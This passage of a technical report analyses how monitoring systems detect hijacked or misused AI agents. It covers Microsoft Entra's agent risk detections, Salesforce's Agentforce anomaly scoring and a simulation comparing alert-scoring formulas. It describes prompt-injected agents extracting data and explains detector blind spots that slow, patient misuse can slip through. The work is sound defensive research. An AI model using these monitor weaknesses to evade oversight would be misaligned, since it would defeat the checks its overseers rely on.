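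Microsoft's deployment guidance rates the effect on users as low and states that "legitimate agents are unaffected". That would be true only if the detections never flagged legitimate activity, yet Microsoft gives administrators a "Confirm safe" option for false positives. Choosing this option also tells ID Protection to avoid flagging similar activity in future, while choosing "Dismiss risk" allows the flagging to continue. If an administrator mistakes a hijacking for a new assignment and confirms it as safe, the next similar hijacking may go unnoticed.

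Even when a block is correct, the company still has to fix the cause. For ordinary software, Microsoft recommends adding a new credential and removing the compromised one. This should also work for an agent with a stolen credential. A hijacked or overreaching agent would misuse the new credential in the same way, so the company would have to change the agent's permissions, its instructions or the material it reads.

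### Responses short of a block

Microsoft has announced gentler responses for agents. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, introduced them on 19 October. According to Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026), Entra will be able to do the following as an agent's risk rises:

- remove its permission to change things but let it keep reading
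- limit the data, services and network routes it can use
- end temporary access early
- make it wait for a person to approve important actions

It can also shut the agent down, according to *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026). The controls were in private preview in October, and Microsoft planned to make them more widely available around its Ignite conference in November. They require the E7 subscription, at $99 per user per month, or Agent 365 with another security product.

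Read-only access would be a good response to an agent that might delete something, but it would do little against a thief, who could still read and copy data. Limiting the agent to the few files its current task needs would be more useful against theft.

Human approval is the closest equivalent to a second factor, since a legitimate agent can resume work once somebody approves its action. But the approver has to judge whether the action is right, while an employee answering a second-factor prompt only has to know whether she is signing in. That judgment would have been hard to make from the PocketOS request alone.

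The new risk rating also draws on more evidence than the six detections, combining signals about identity, data, computers, cloud services, networks and the agent's running software. It rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended, which resembles Kurtz and Krawiecka's proposal to compare each action with the task. The rating might catch the invoice agent opening the payroll folder if the signals include individual files.

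### Figures that Microsoft does not publish

Microsoft's documentation for the six detections does not state how many extra sign-ins count as a spike or how long ID Protection takes to learn an agent's baseline. It also gives no recall or false-positive rate. Microsoft turns off its unfamiliar sign-in properties detection for at least a new human user's first five days, and can turn it off again after a long period of inactivity. If it treats agents similarly, short-lived or rarely active agents may seldom have a working baseline.

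The documentation does not specify which risk level each agent detection produces, except that an administrator's confirmation always sets the risk to high, so the blocking template is hard to evaluate. If access to an unfamiliar resource usually produces a medium rating, the template will rarely block either a legitimate agent on a new assignment or a hijacked one. If it usually produces a high rating, the template could block both. If 50 million agents were active and covered by the template, even one false high rating a day per 100,000 agents would cause 500 false blocks a day.

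A company can measure part of the detections' accuracy itself. Microsoft advises administrators to start a blocking policy in report-only mode, which shows its likely effect without refusing any tokens. After a month, the company could examine each agent that the policy would have blocked and count the mistakes. To measure recall, it would need to stage attacks on its own agents, as the red team did in the TraceAegis exercise, because the count would leave out misuse that nobody noticed.

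A list of detections doesn't show how often each one is right, so comparing Entra with specialist UEBA products, such as those Exabeam and Securonix market for agents, requires recall and false-positive rates measured on the same data.

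## Salesforce's monitoring of its customers' agents

Salesforce's customers build agents on its Agentforce platform to answer questions and act on sales and service records. In *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a talk at the [un]prompted security conference in San Francisco in March 2026, Salesforce security data scientists Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) described a system that reduces about 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts. The alert count gives some measure of the work the system creates for analysts, which Microsoft's documentation does not provide for its own agent detections. Most of the published detail comes from notes that a third party made from an attendee's transcript of the talk, and all the figures are the speakers' own.

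The system was still a pilot. It monitored 55,000 customer organisations and more than 12,000 active agents a day, with an average of up to 150 prompts per agent. It covers agents that run on Agentforce, so Salesforce would presumably need separate monitoring for an outside agent that connects with an OAuth token, as Drift did.

### Actions instead of prompts

Prompts are customers' data, so Salesforce's security team cannot read them. The team's system instead uses records of the tools agents call, the data they read and the API requests they make. Liu and colleagues similarly designed TraceAegis around tool calls because companies often keep prompts confidential.

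According to the speakers, filtering prompts would not be enough, because a user can ask a harmless question and the agent can still plan to read records that the answer does not require. They worried most about an agent whose every action is authorised but whose overall purpose is malicious. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports weaknesses that let attackers use planted instructions to extract customer data through Agentforce agents.

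*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of research, separates detectors that use signals such as the number and order of calls from those that compare an agent's full record with its goals. Salesforce's system is the first kind and cannot determine whether an agent read a salary field because somebody asked it to. The customer may be able to, because Agentforce's session records include users' inputs and the agent's reasoning steps, according to the trade publication APMdigest. Salesforce could therefore detect the unusual read and leave the customer to check whether someone requested it.

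A compromise is to let software score each prompt and give analysts only the scores. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026), presented at a conference in May, described a proof of concept that included scores for prompt injection and toxicity from the model's existing safety filters.

### Three baselines for one session

The system compares each session with three baselines: what the user normally does, what the agent normally does, and what is normal in that customer's organisation. It then combines the departures into one priority. Some invented cases show how the three might differ:

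| Session | User | Agent | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee tries the reporting agent for the first time | Unusual | Normal | Normal |
| A support agent starts reading order histories, which its user reads every day | Normal | Unusual | Normal |
| Planted instructions make a support agent collect salary records | Unusual | Unusual | Unusual |
| An intruder in an employee's account asks the reporting agent for its usual reports | Unusual | Normal | Normal |

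Requiring agreement removes the first two cases, which are harmless, and keeps the third. It also removes the fourth, the intruder, because it looks the same as the first. A system that adds up departures from baseline could still flag the intruder if the user's departure were large enough.

Suppose there are 360,000 sessions a day, with five prompts in each. If one baseline wrongly flags 1% of sessions, analysts get 3,600 false alerts a day. If an alert instead requires three baselines to agree, and each wrongly flags 1% of sessions independently of the others, all three wrongly flag about one session in a million, which is about one false alert every three days.

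The three baselines are no more independent than the flags in Section 1, because one unusually large but legitimate report can exceed all of them. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a page on the same website as the notes, nevertheless calls agreement between all three nearly impossible by chance. In an organisation with only one agent, the agent's baseline and the organisation's contain the same sessions and will nearly always agree. The third baseline helps most where a company has many agents doing similar work.

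The speakers also reported far fewer false alerts with baselines for agents than with baselines for users alone, because an agent's job is narrower than a person's. They gave no false-alert rate for either.

### Features that measure the data

The features that worked describe how much data an agent reads and which data it is:

- the number of database calls in a session
- the share of the available data that the agent reads
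- how rarely agents read the fields involved
- whether the customer has marked those fields as personal or sensitive

The system updates its history of these measures daily and scores each session by how many standard deviations it is from the average.

The share of data read could reveal a bulk export like the Drift thief's, which would not show up in the number of calls. The last two features could reveal a much smaller theft. If an agent that handles delivery complaints reads ten customers' bank details, the number of calls and the share of data may both be normal, but the fields it reads are unusual.

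Another feature that failed was a calculator that scored the complexity of each database query. The team expected thieves to write elaborate queries, but on Agentforce the agent writes them. A sales manager who asks which customers in Ohio renewed last quarter without opening a support case may lead the agent to write a long query with several conditions, while a thief who asks for every contact leads it to write a very short one. The score therefore mostly reflected how the agents worked, and the team dropped it.

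The team also used a single table of log data for each query instead of combining several, which cut the model's retraining time to a third. Huang's more elaborate proof of concept used over 30 features, including query keywords and the use of IP addresses. It applied k-means clustering to sort agents into a chosen number of groups with similar behaviour. An agent far from the centre of its group is unusual even if it has always behaved that way, so this method could expose an agent with excessive permissions that a comparison with its own past would miss.

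Rittinghouse and Huang recommended measuring how much each feature helps predict abuse and keeping only the useful ones. That requires a reliable set of known abuse cases. The team was still marking which past alerts were correct, so its preference for simple features is based more on experience than on published measurements.

### One record for the user and the agent

Salesforce's early engineering logs recorded what happened but not which user or agent caused it. No event linked the requesting user's identifier to that of the agent that carried out the request. Without that link, the three baselines are impossible to build.

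Salesforce's security team asked its engineers for structured records that name the user, the agent and the action together, so that software can search them reliably. Suppose an employee's account reads 3,000 records in a day. If she read them herself, they belong in her baseline. If she asked three agents for ordinary reports, each agent may have behaved normally. If one agent read all 3,000 after she asked about a single customer, something is wrong. A log that names only her account looks the same in all three cases.

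Other products now log both the agent and the user it acts for. Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* describes an audit log that attributes an action to the agent and, where relevant, to the user who authorised it. Microsoft uses separate fields to record who initiated an event and who performed it.

Salesforce's customers get part of this information in their own logs. *Invocable Action Event Type* describes a log of the actions that agents trigger, with a field for the agent action responsible. Salesforce added that field after it introduced the log, so older records lack it. Another log identifies the agent and its session, but it only covers use inside Salesforce's own web and mobile apps.

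Outside agents are harder to trace. Auth0, which makes sign-in software, points out that their calls to Salesforce can look like the user's own. An outside system can attach its own request identifier to a call, and Salesforce recommends using it to match records on both sides. This helps an investigation, but a thief can also attach an identifier, so it doesn't prove that the real agent made the call.

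### Two weeks of noise and a day's delay

Rittinghouse and Huang told security teams to expect extra false alerts during an agent's first 14 days. They advised marking those alerts as coming from a new agent, because analysts who aren't expecting them may stop trusting the system.

Fourteen days is a rule of thumb, and according to *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, no published study has established the best baseline length for different kinds of agent. Two weeks include two weekends but may miss the end of a month. They also give only a rough estimate of normal variation. If an agent's daily totals follow a bell curve, a standard deviation calculated from 14 of them is typically wrong by about 20%.

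New agents can make up much of the workload. If agents last 140 days on average and all last beyond the two-week warm-up period, a tenth of them are in that period at any time, or 1,200 on a platform with 12,000 agents. Ignoring their alerts would give an attacker 1,200 possible targets, and the behaviour of an agent hijacked during warm-up could become part of its baseline.

The organisation's baseline could substitute for the agent's during this period, as in Ghantasala and colleagues' method of blending histories. But many companies do not have a good baseline for agents at any level. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey in which many security teams struggled to establish what was normal for their agents.

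Salesforce's pilot rebuilt its baselines overnight and detected unusual sessions 12 to 24 hours late. That is too late to stop a fast theft or deletion. Salesforce planned to keep the baselines in fast memory and score sessions as they ran. For the most extreme scores, software would then end the session or revoke the token without waiting for an analyst.

Before offering this to customers, the team planned a purple-team exercise, in which attackers would stage misuse and defenders would work with them to adjust the model to catch it. Such tests would also need many legitimate but unusual sessions, because when blocking is automatic, each false alert interrupts legitimate work.

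### A distance that analysts can understand

The team chose a simple distance-based algorithm over a neural network, accepting that it might be less accurate. A standard version of such a measure combines the z-scores of several features:

distance = √(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²)

Suppose a session has z-scores of 1 for database calls, 4 for the share of data read and 8 for the rarity of the fields. The distance is √(1 + 16 + 64) = 9. The rarity of the fields contributes 64 of the 81 under the root, or 79%, so an analyst knows to look at those fields first.

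Salesforce sends the features behind each alert to a language model, which writes a plain-English explanation for the customer. When the score is a simple distance, each feature's contribution can be listed, so the language model can give the actual reasons for the score. A neural network's score would not come with such a list, and the language model might write a plausible but wrong explanation. Even a correct explanation covers only why the session was unusual, so the customer still has to find out whether it was misuse.

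Simple distances, like Trackly's points, can count the same event twice. If an agent makes more calls whenever it reads more data, one large report increases both z-scores. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for such correlations, but its result doesn't divide neatly into one contribution per feature.

### What 30 alerts a day can mean

The notes describe 1.8 million prompts and 30 alerts as a signal-to-noise ratio of 60,000 to 1. It is really a ratio of prompts to alerts. A program that picked 30 prompts at random each day would achieve the same ratio. The speakers gave neither recall nor the share of alerts that were real, and the same 30 alerts are compatible with very different results:

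| Misused sessions a day | Real alerts among the 30 | Recall | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 10% |
| 30 | 15 | 50% | 50% |
| 300 | 30 | 10% | 100% |

A team also partly chooses how many alerts it gets. Rittinghouse and Huang advised adjusting the detection logic to fit an alert budget, and any team can get down to 30 alerts by raising the threshold.

Even if every alert were false and concerned a different agent, the system would wrongly flag at most 30 of 12,000 agents a day, or 0.25%. At that rate, an organisation with one active agent would get an alert about every 400 days on average. This workload is manageable and far below what the 1% false-positive rate in Section 1's example would produce. Judging whether the system detects enough misuse to justify the workload requires the scoring of past alerts and the purple-team tests, which were unfinished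 in March.

### The guide's 4,151 rows

Salesforce also advises customers on building their own detectors. Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis* uses a fictional employee, Emma Martin, who copies records before leaving for another company. Her account normally reads a mean of 99 rows a day, with a standard deviation of 36.44. On 2 March it reads 4,151:

z = (4,151 − 99) / 36.44 ≈ 111

Any sensible threshold would catch this, but the alert might come late. In the guide's sample log, her account had read 111 rows by early morning, a z-score of 0.3. At 14:31 it began opening lists of all the company's contacts, accounts and cases, usually 250 rows at a time. The first of these requests raised the day's total to 361 rows and its z-score to 7.2. The sample shows nine more requests within about a second. A detector that keeps a running total could have raised an alert at the first request,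 while one that waits for the day's total would have been hours late.

A patient thief could avoid the alert. With a threshold of 3, the account can read 208 rows a day without triggering it, which leaves about 109 for the thief if Martin reads her usual 99. Copying the extra 4,052 rows at that rate would take a little over five weeks.

The guide's sample code sets the z-score to zero whenever an account's standard deviation is zero, a weakness that affects software more than people. An agent that reads exactly 50 rows every night has a standard deviation of zero, so it could read 50,000 rows one night without triggering this check. Setting a minimum standard deviation of 5 rows would give that night a z-score of 9,990.

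Martin's activity also triggers three other findings, each with a score out of 10. The guide suggests adding the four together with weights that the customer chooses. With equal weights of 0.25, the result is:

| Finding | Score | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Far more rows than usual | 10 | 2.50 |
| Lists of all records instead of her own | 8 | 2.00 |
| 11 requests in 58 seconds | 8 | 2.00 |
| First access to support cases | 7 | 1.75 |
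| **Total** | | **8.25** |

Combining the four findings gives the analyst a single alert. But opening complete lists produces more rows and can include new types of record, so the findings are not independent evidence. An employee promoted to regional manager might score nearly as high on her first day. The guide recommends resetting baselines when somebody's role changes, and resetting them would also make sense when an administrator gives an agent new tools.

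A summed score also detects large thefts better than small ones. If a hijacked agent reads one payroll record for the first time, it might trigger only the last finding and score 1.75 out of 10. An agent's first access to sensitive data should be able to raise an alert whatever its total score.

Salesforce also sells ready-made anomaly detection. Its *ApiAnomalyEvent* covers unusual API calls by users, but the guide warns that this and similar detections can take hours. For an immediate response, the guide recommends fixed rules. These can block a request or require a second factor when, for example, somebody opens more than a set number of records, though only blocking is practical for unattended agents.

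### Steady integrations and conversational agents

The guide sorts accounts into four classes by their activity. Normal users work in business hours, power users read more data, administrators are often active at weekends, and integration accounts have a "predictable, steady stream of activity 24/7". The last description suits an agent that checks each new order as it arrives from customers around the world, but not one that answers employees' questions, because that agent's activity follows the employees' working hours.

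Using one baseline for every day of the week would hide a weekend theft through an agent that is used mostly on weekdays. Suppose a sales assistant answers 300 questions each weekday and 10 each weekend day. It averages about 217 a day, with a standard deviation of about 131. If an intruder asks it 300 extra questions on a Saturday, the day's total of 310 has a z-score of 0.7. Against a separate weekend baseline with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the z-score would be 60.

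The assistant's tasks may vary much more than its hours, since people ask it different things. A company could base the expected hours of such an agent on those of a normal user, and its expected client software and network addresses on those of an integration.

Some agents answer questions by day and update records at night. The guide warns that accounts with two purposes make anomaly detection noisier. Giving each job its own agent identity would produce two simpler baselines.

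The guide also notes that integrations often have predictable spikes, which customers can filter out with an allowlist. Allowlisting a whole account would be dangerous, because the Drift thief exported data in bulk through an integration. The allowlist should specify the expected job, time and size.

For longer patterns, such as the rush at the end of a quarter, the guide suggests forecasting each account's activity with a time-series model. One option is Moirai, a pretrained model from Salesforce's researchers that can forecast several measures together, such as API calls and exported reports. The customer's software then flags activity far above the forecast. A new agent has no quarter-end in its history, so the first quarter-end may still cause a false alert long after the 14-day warm-up.

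## A simulated company in which scoring methods were compared

Microsoft and Salesforce have not published the recall of their detections for agents. Recall is hard to measure in a real company because nobody has a complete list of the misuse in its logs. In a simulation, the researcher plants the attacks and so knows which events are part of them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Jérémy Canale, November 2026) used a simulated company to test rules, baselines and several ways of combining them on the same logs.

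### 200 people, 23 services and 26 kinds of attack

Canale modelled the company on Google's public descriptions of its systems, without using Google's data. The simulated company's 200 people have 343 devices, and its 23 services, including mail, search, storage and backups, run on 166 machines. Together they produce 415,040 events a day in 35 logs.

Ten of the 26 attack types involve people's accounts, such as an account that connects from Zurich and then from São Paulo 40 minutes later. Eight involve non-human identities, such as a service that sends many times its usual amount of data to a new destination. The other eight involve malicious code running inside a service's containers. The logs also contain harmless events that resemble attacks, such as nightly backups and engineers using emergency access during an outage.

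Each run lasts 36 hours, and the detectors use the first 12 to learn. Most results are averages over ten runs, which contain 359 attacks after the learning period. Canale wrote ten of the attack types only after finalising the rules, which makes this a fairer test than Trackly's, where the rules also defined the anomalies. But the simulated company logs everything, including the identifiers needed to link one log to another, so a real company would probably get worse results.

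### Ten false alarms a day

The signatures, 29 fixed patterns for suspicious events, found 73% of the attacks, more than the baselines did. They also raised 4,640 false alarms a day, which would take 77 hours to examine at one minute each. Recall, the share of attacks found, does not account for this work.

Canale therefore compares detectors by their recall within an alert budget of ten false alarms a day. He sorts each detector's alerts from the highest score to the lowest, goes down the list until the false alarms exceed ten a day, and counts the attacks found by then. Signatures find no attacks within that budget, and 1% of them within a budget of 100 false alarms a day.

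The simulated company suffers about 36 attacks a day. With the same budget, a company that suffered one a month would examine about 300 false alarms for each attack.

### What the baselines learn about services

The baselines use novelty and z-scores, the two measures described in Section 1. For non-human identities, they flag:

- a caller that has never connected to the service before
- a new call path, meaning that one service calls a function of another for the first time
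- a new outside destination for a service's data
- a new reader of a dataset
- an unusual volume of file reads or of calls along a known path

Flagging new destinations could expose the hijacked invoice agent that Trackly's rules missed. A single signal like this often has a harmless cause, so the results depend heavily on how the software combines several signals.

### Discounting rules that fire often

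Each rule or baseline gives its signals a score s between 0 and 1. Canale reduces the score according to f, the number of times a day that the rule fires:

w = s / (1 + f / 10)

Every account or service has a risk r, which starts at 0. Each new signal about it raises the risk, with the old value on the right-hand side:

r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

If each weight w were the independent probability that a signal came from an attack, r would be the probability that at least one signal did. The value of r cannot exceed 1.

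Suppose the hijacked invoice agent sends data to a new destination and also calls a service it has never used. The rules that detect these actions almost never fire, so f is close to 0 and a score of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.5. The first signal raises the risk to 0.5, and the second raises it to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is above the alert line of 0.7. The software also requires either signals from two different rules or one signal with a weight of at least 0.5, and this case meets both conditions.

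A rule with a score of 0.5 that fires 100 times a day gets a weight of 0.5 / 11, or about 0.045, which would raise a risk of 0.5 only to 0.52.

The risk score halves every six hours, so two signals of 0.5 reach the alert threshold only if they come within about two hours of each other. The Drift thief's first two visits to Cloudflare were 21 hours apart, so each would have had to trigger an alert by itself. A longer half-life would let the risk from such visits add up, but it would do the same for harmless signals. When Canale lengthened the half-life from 1 hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day, and recall within the budget fell from 56% to 33%.

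### Fixed points and discounted weights

The table compares the formula with other methods:

| Method | False alarms a day | Recall, all alerts | Recall within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Baselines alone | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Tuned rules alone | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Rules and baselines, scores added | 399 | 61% | 2% |
| Rules and baselines, milder discount | 290 | 62% | 10% |
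| Rules and baselines, Canale's formula | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Tuned rules and baselines, Canale's formula | 11 | 63% | 63% |

Adding scores is similar to how Haque and colleagues use fixed points in Trackly. Adding scores found about as many attacks as the main formula, but it ranked so many harmless accounts above them that only 2% were within the budget. The milder discount divides the score by 1 + log(1 + f), which leaves frequent rules with much more weight than the main formula does. With natural logarithms and f at 1,000, a score of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.06, compared with 0.005 under the main formula.

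Tuning matters as much as the formula. If a rule fires on an account's ordinary work in the first 12 hours, the software switches that rule off for that account, much as a security team keeps a list of exceptions. The rules found nothing within the budget before tuning and 52% after it. Combining the tuned rules with baselines added 11 percentage points.

The invoice agent shows why exceptions are still necessary. It starts a session every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, and each one triggers four of Trackly's rules. Suppose these rules fire for no other account and their points serve as the scores. One session then adds about 0.11 to the agent's risk, compared with 1.2 points in Trackly. But sessions start faster than the risk can decay, so the agent would pass 0.7 after 14 sessions, a little over three hours. The agent would also reduce the weight of those rules for every employee, since f counts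 all of a rule's firings.

Budgeted recall is a generous measure because the threshold is chosen with hindsight. Canale also set thresholds on three runs and applied them to the other seven. The formula with tuned rules kept its recall, though four of the seven runs exceeded ten false alarms a day. Recall for tuned rules alone fell to 43%, because many of their alerts had identical scores and the threshold had to include or exclude them all together. Trackly's coarse scores would have the same problem.

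Fixed points are easier to explain than the formula, which also requires an analyst to know how often each rule has been firing, and under which the same event may count for less next month. The analyst can still list each signal's contribution, because the values of −log(1 − w) add up. With weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.045, the two rare signals each contribute 48% and the common one 3%.

The final risk should not be read as a probability, though. Canale measured the average squared error of the scores as predictions of whether an alert was real. Before tuning, the formula's scores had an error of 0.24, close to the 0.25 that always answering 50% would give.

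The formula can also count the same event more than once. If moving an agent sets off three new-origin signals of 0.5 each, its risk rises to 0.875. In a version with the milder discount, Canale required agreement between separate detectors instead of separate rules. This reduced false alarms from 290 to 78 a day, while recall fell only from 62% to 58%.

### A test in which rarity did not help

Other evidence casts doubt on the value of rarity by itself. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested five ways of ranking alerts on eight datasets, one from a real company's network and seven from test networks. They measured how often a method ranked a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 50%:

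| Ranking method | Average over eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Number of different rules that fired on the same machine or address within an hour | 87% |
| Number of alerts there within a minute | 81% |
| Severity assigned by the rule's author | 72% |
| Irregular timing | 57% |
| Rarity of the rule within a day | 48% |
| Weighted mixture of all five | 92% |

Ranking by rarity did poorly partly because an attack can trigger the same rule hundreds of times, which makes the rule look common. In one dataset, 98% of the alerts were real, and the ranking put nearly all of them at the bottom. Results also varied when real alerts were a small share of the total, from 99% on a dataset with 44 real alerts among 9,186 to 40% on one with 51 among 1,819.

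The two studies differ less than they appear to. Canale weights signals by rarity and accumulates them on an account, and an alert usually requires two different rules. This resembles the best single method that Uetz and colleagues found. Both studies support looking for several kinds of unusual behaviour at once, but a company should test the frequency discount on its own logs before relying on it.

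Irregular timing did not do significantly better than chance. This result does not support assuming that an agent's scheduled work is harmless and its irregular work suspicious.

To score an alert, the mixture uses events from up to half an hour afterwards (or half a day, for rarity and timing). When it used only earlier events, its average fell from 92% to 75%. An immediate block would have to rely on this weaker version.

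### Recall for non-human identities

Canale's appendices give separate results for each family of attacks. These count all alerts, however many false ones come with them:

| Method | False alarms a day | People | Non-human identities | Code in containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 4,640 | 78% | 38% | 90% |
| Baselines alone | 317 | 57% | 38% | 67% |
| Order of events | 14,000 | 81% | 56% | 41% |
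| Canale's formula, untuned rules | 30 | 58% | 54% | 71% |

The baselines did much worse on non-human identities than on people, though one might expect services to behave more regularly. Three of the eight attack types probably account for most of the shortfall: exporting whole tables from a database, scanning all of a large table, and copying unusual amounts of data between sites. The ten runs contained 39 such attacks, and no method that could work within an alert budget found any of them. If attacks were spread evenly over the eight types, missing these three would limit recall to 62.5%, so the formula's recall of 54% would mean it found most attacks of the other five types.

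The baselines missed these attacks because they did not measure database rows or copying between sites. Canale then added z-scores for both. The database scores compare the number of rows each account reads from each table with the usual number for that hour of the day. With these scores, the most complete version of the detector found 29 of the 39 attacks and raised no extra false alarms.

A version that ignored the hour also found 22 of the 25 database attacks. It found only 2 of the 14 copying attacks, compared with 7 for the hourly version, because large nightly backups made large transfers seem normal at any time. An agent with separate day and night jobs would need hourly baselines for the same reason. Canale wrote the new baselines after seeing the gap, so their success does not show how well they would detect an attack nobody had thought of.

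New call paths were much easier to detect. In a separate test, the combined detector found all 23 new paths when the logs contained five-minute totals of every call between services, and 19 when they contained a sample of one call in 1,024. A company that wants to know when an agent first uses a tool should therefore count every call, even if it keeps full details of only a few.

### How far these services resemble agents

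The simulated services resemble narrow agents in some ways. Each has its own identity, a limited job and a known set of services to call, and many work at all hours. An attack that makes a legitimate service call something new would leave records similar to those left by a hijacked agent doing the same.

But an ordinary service follows a fixed program, while an agent may take a new approach or take on new work because a user asked. The simulation also has no agents that act in a user's name and no attacks through planted text. Its results are therefore most relevant to an agent like the invoice matcher, and probably overstate how well the scoring methods would work for a general assistant.

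In one experiment, the formula detected 70% of attacks that used a new malicious program when no new harmless programs were arriving on employees' computers, but only 5% when 300 arrived each day. The rule for unfamiliar programs was firing so often that the formula gave its signals almost no weight. The same could happen to the new-call rule if a company's assistants kept making harmless calls they had never made before, and a thief's new calls would then add little to the risk score.

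### Linking risk across identities

An attack may leave one faint signal on an employee's account, another on her laptop and a third on a service she controls. Canale connects these signals by linking accounts, devices, services and datasets that appear in the same events. A signal about one of them adds 40% of its weight to the risk of each of the others directly linked to it.

Suppose an employee's account and the agent acting for her each have one signal with a weight of 0.65. Scored separately, both stay below the alert line. When they are linked, each also receives 0.26 from the other, which raises both risks to 1 − 0.35 × 0.74 = 0.74. Entra's rule for risky users also passes risk from a person to an agent, but these links work in both directions.

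Canale tested the links by removing them while keeping the same attacks and signals. Eight of the attack types leave evidence in two or more parts of the company's systems, such as the administrators' tools and the running services. For these attacks, the links raised recall within the budget from 62% to 81%. For attacks confined to one part, they raised it only from 63% to 66%. Over all attacks, recall reached 71%, 19 points above tuned rules alone.

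Linking also creates more work. At the detector's normal threshold, it raised false alarms from 11 to 19 a day. Canale groups the alerts on one account or device within 24 hours into a file for an analyst. With the links, the complete detector produced 4.3 files for each attack it found, compared with 2.2 for the formula alone, so a team would need to merge files about the same attack.

To keep one popular service from spreading risk to everyone, Canale blocks risk from passing through anything with more than 150 neighbours. The assistant in the Entra example, with 2,000 users, would exceed that limit, so a false alert about one employee would not spread to the others. A real warning about the assistant would also not reach the people it acts for.

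The quality of the links depends on the records used to make them. When Canale withheld the list that matches devices to their owners, false alarms under the formula rose by 64%, because a person and her laptop became separate identities that could each cause an alert. For agents, the equivalent is a record linking user and agent, which Salesforce's early logs lacked.

### Ten times the fleet

Canale multiplied the company's people and traffic by up to ten and kept the budget at ten false alarms a day. He tested a version that sends severe signals from containers straight to analysts and uses the formula for the rest. That version's recall within the budget fell from 62% to 32%.

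Detecting attacks was harder at ten times the size because there was ten times as much harmless activity that could outrank them. Computing power was not the obstacle, since every detector in this test cost less than $0.0003 per million events at either size.

A company would probably hire more analysts if it hired ten times as many people, but it may not do so when it adds thousands of agents, since agents are attractive partly because they need few staff. Without more analysts, it could either accept lower recall or rank alerts better, for example by giving more weight to agents that can reach sensitive data.

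### Attacks nobody had tuned for

The complete pipeline combines the tuned rules, baselines, formula and links, and sends rare, severe signals straight to analysts. A language model then reviews the less risky alerts and can close those it classifies as harmless, within fixed limits. Over three two-day runs, the pipeline found 61% of the attacks and raised 5.8 false alarms a day.

That average combines two very different detection rates. The pipeline found 113 of the 128 attacks (88%) from the 16 types that existed when Canale tuned the rules, but 14 of the 81 (17%) from the ten types he wrote later.

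A baseline can detect only changes in something it measures, so anomaly detection can miss unfamiliar attacks even though, as Axelsson noted, it is supposed to be good at catching them. The ten later types include three that involve large exports or copying, which the pipeline's baselines did not cover, and others that depend on timing or travel. Part of the fall therefore comes from missing measurements, which a company could add once it had thought of them. The 17% is still the better guide to how the pipeline would do against a new form of misuse, and misuse of agents is changing quickly.

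A model trained on labelled attacks seemed to combine the signals better than the formula did. On seven runs, it found 59% of attacks within the budget, compared with 45% for the formula. It still found 59% when trained without the ten later types. Few companies have enough confirmed cases of misuse of agents to train such a model, but staged attacks could provide some examples.

### Outside the simulation

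Canale also ran the detectors on outside datasets. One of them, CERT, is synthetic too and contains 70 cases of insider misuse at a company of about 1,000 people. With at most ten false alarms a day, the baselines alone found 53% of the cases, linking identities found 47%, and the formula with its strong discount found 30%. The methods' ranking in the main simulation therefore does not hold for every dataset.

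The hardest test used 58 days of real sign-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose data Ghantasala and colleagues also used. The records contained 169 cases of red-team activity after a seven-day warm-up. Baselines found 37% of them but raised 32,000 false alarms a day. The formula raised about three alerts a day, all false.

Only one combination found anything within the budget. Canale added signals from a neural network that had learned which connections between users and computers were likely. The combined detector raised one correct alert, with evidence from 19 of the 169 cases. It also raised 7.5 false alarms a day.

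The records contain only sign-ins, with no information about who owned which machine. In a large laboratory, people and automated accounts constantly connect to computers for the first time, and the red team's connections looked much the same. If a single novelty rule produced all 32,000 daily signals, the formula would reduce a score of 0.5 to a weight of about 0.00016. The log contained nothing else that could confirm that a connection was malicious. A company that records only its agents' sign-ins, and not the calls they make afterwards, would face a similar problem.
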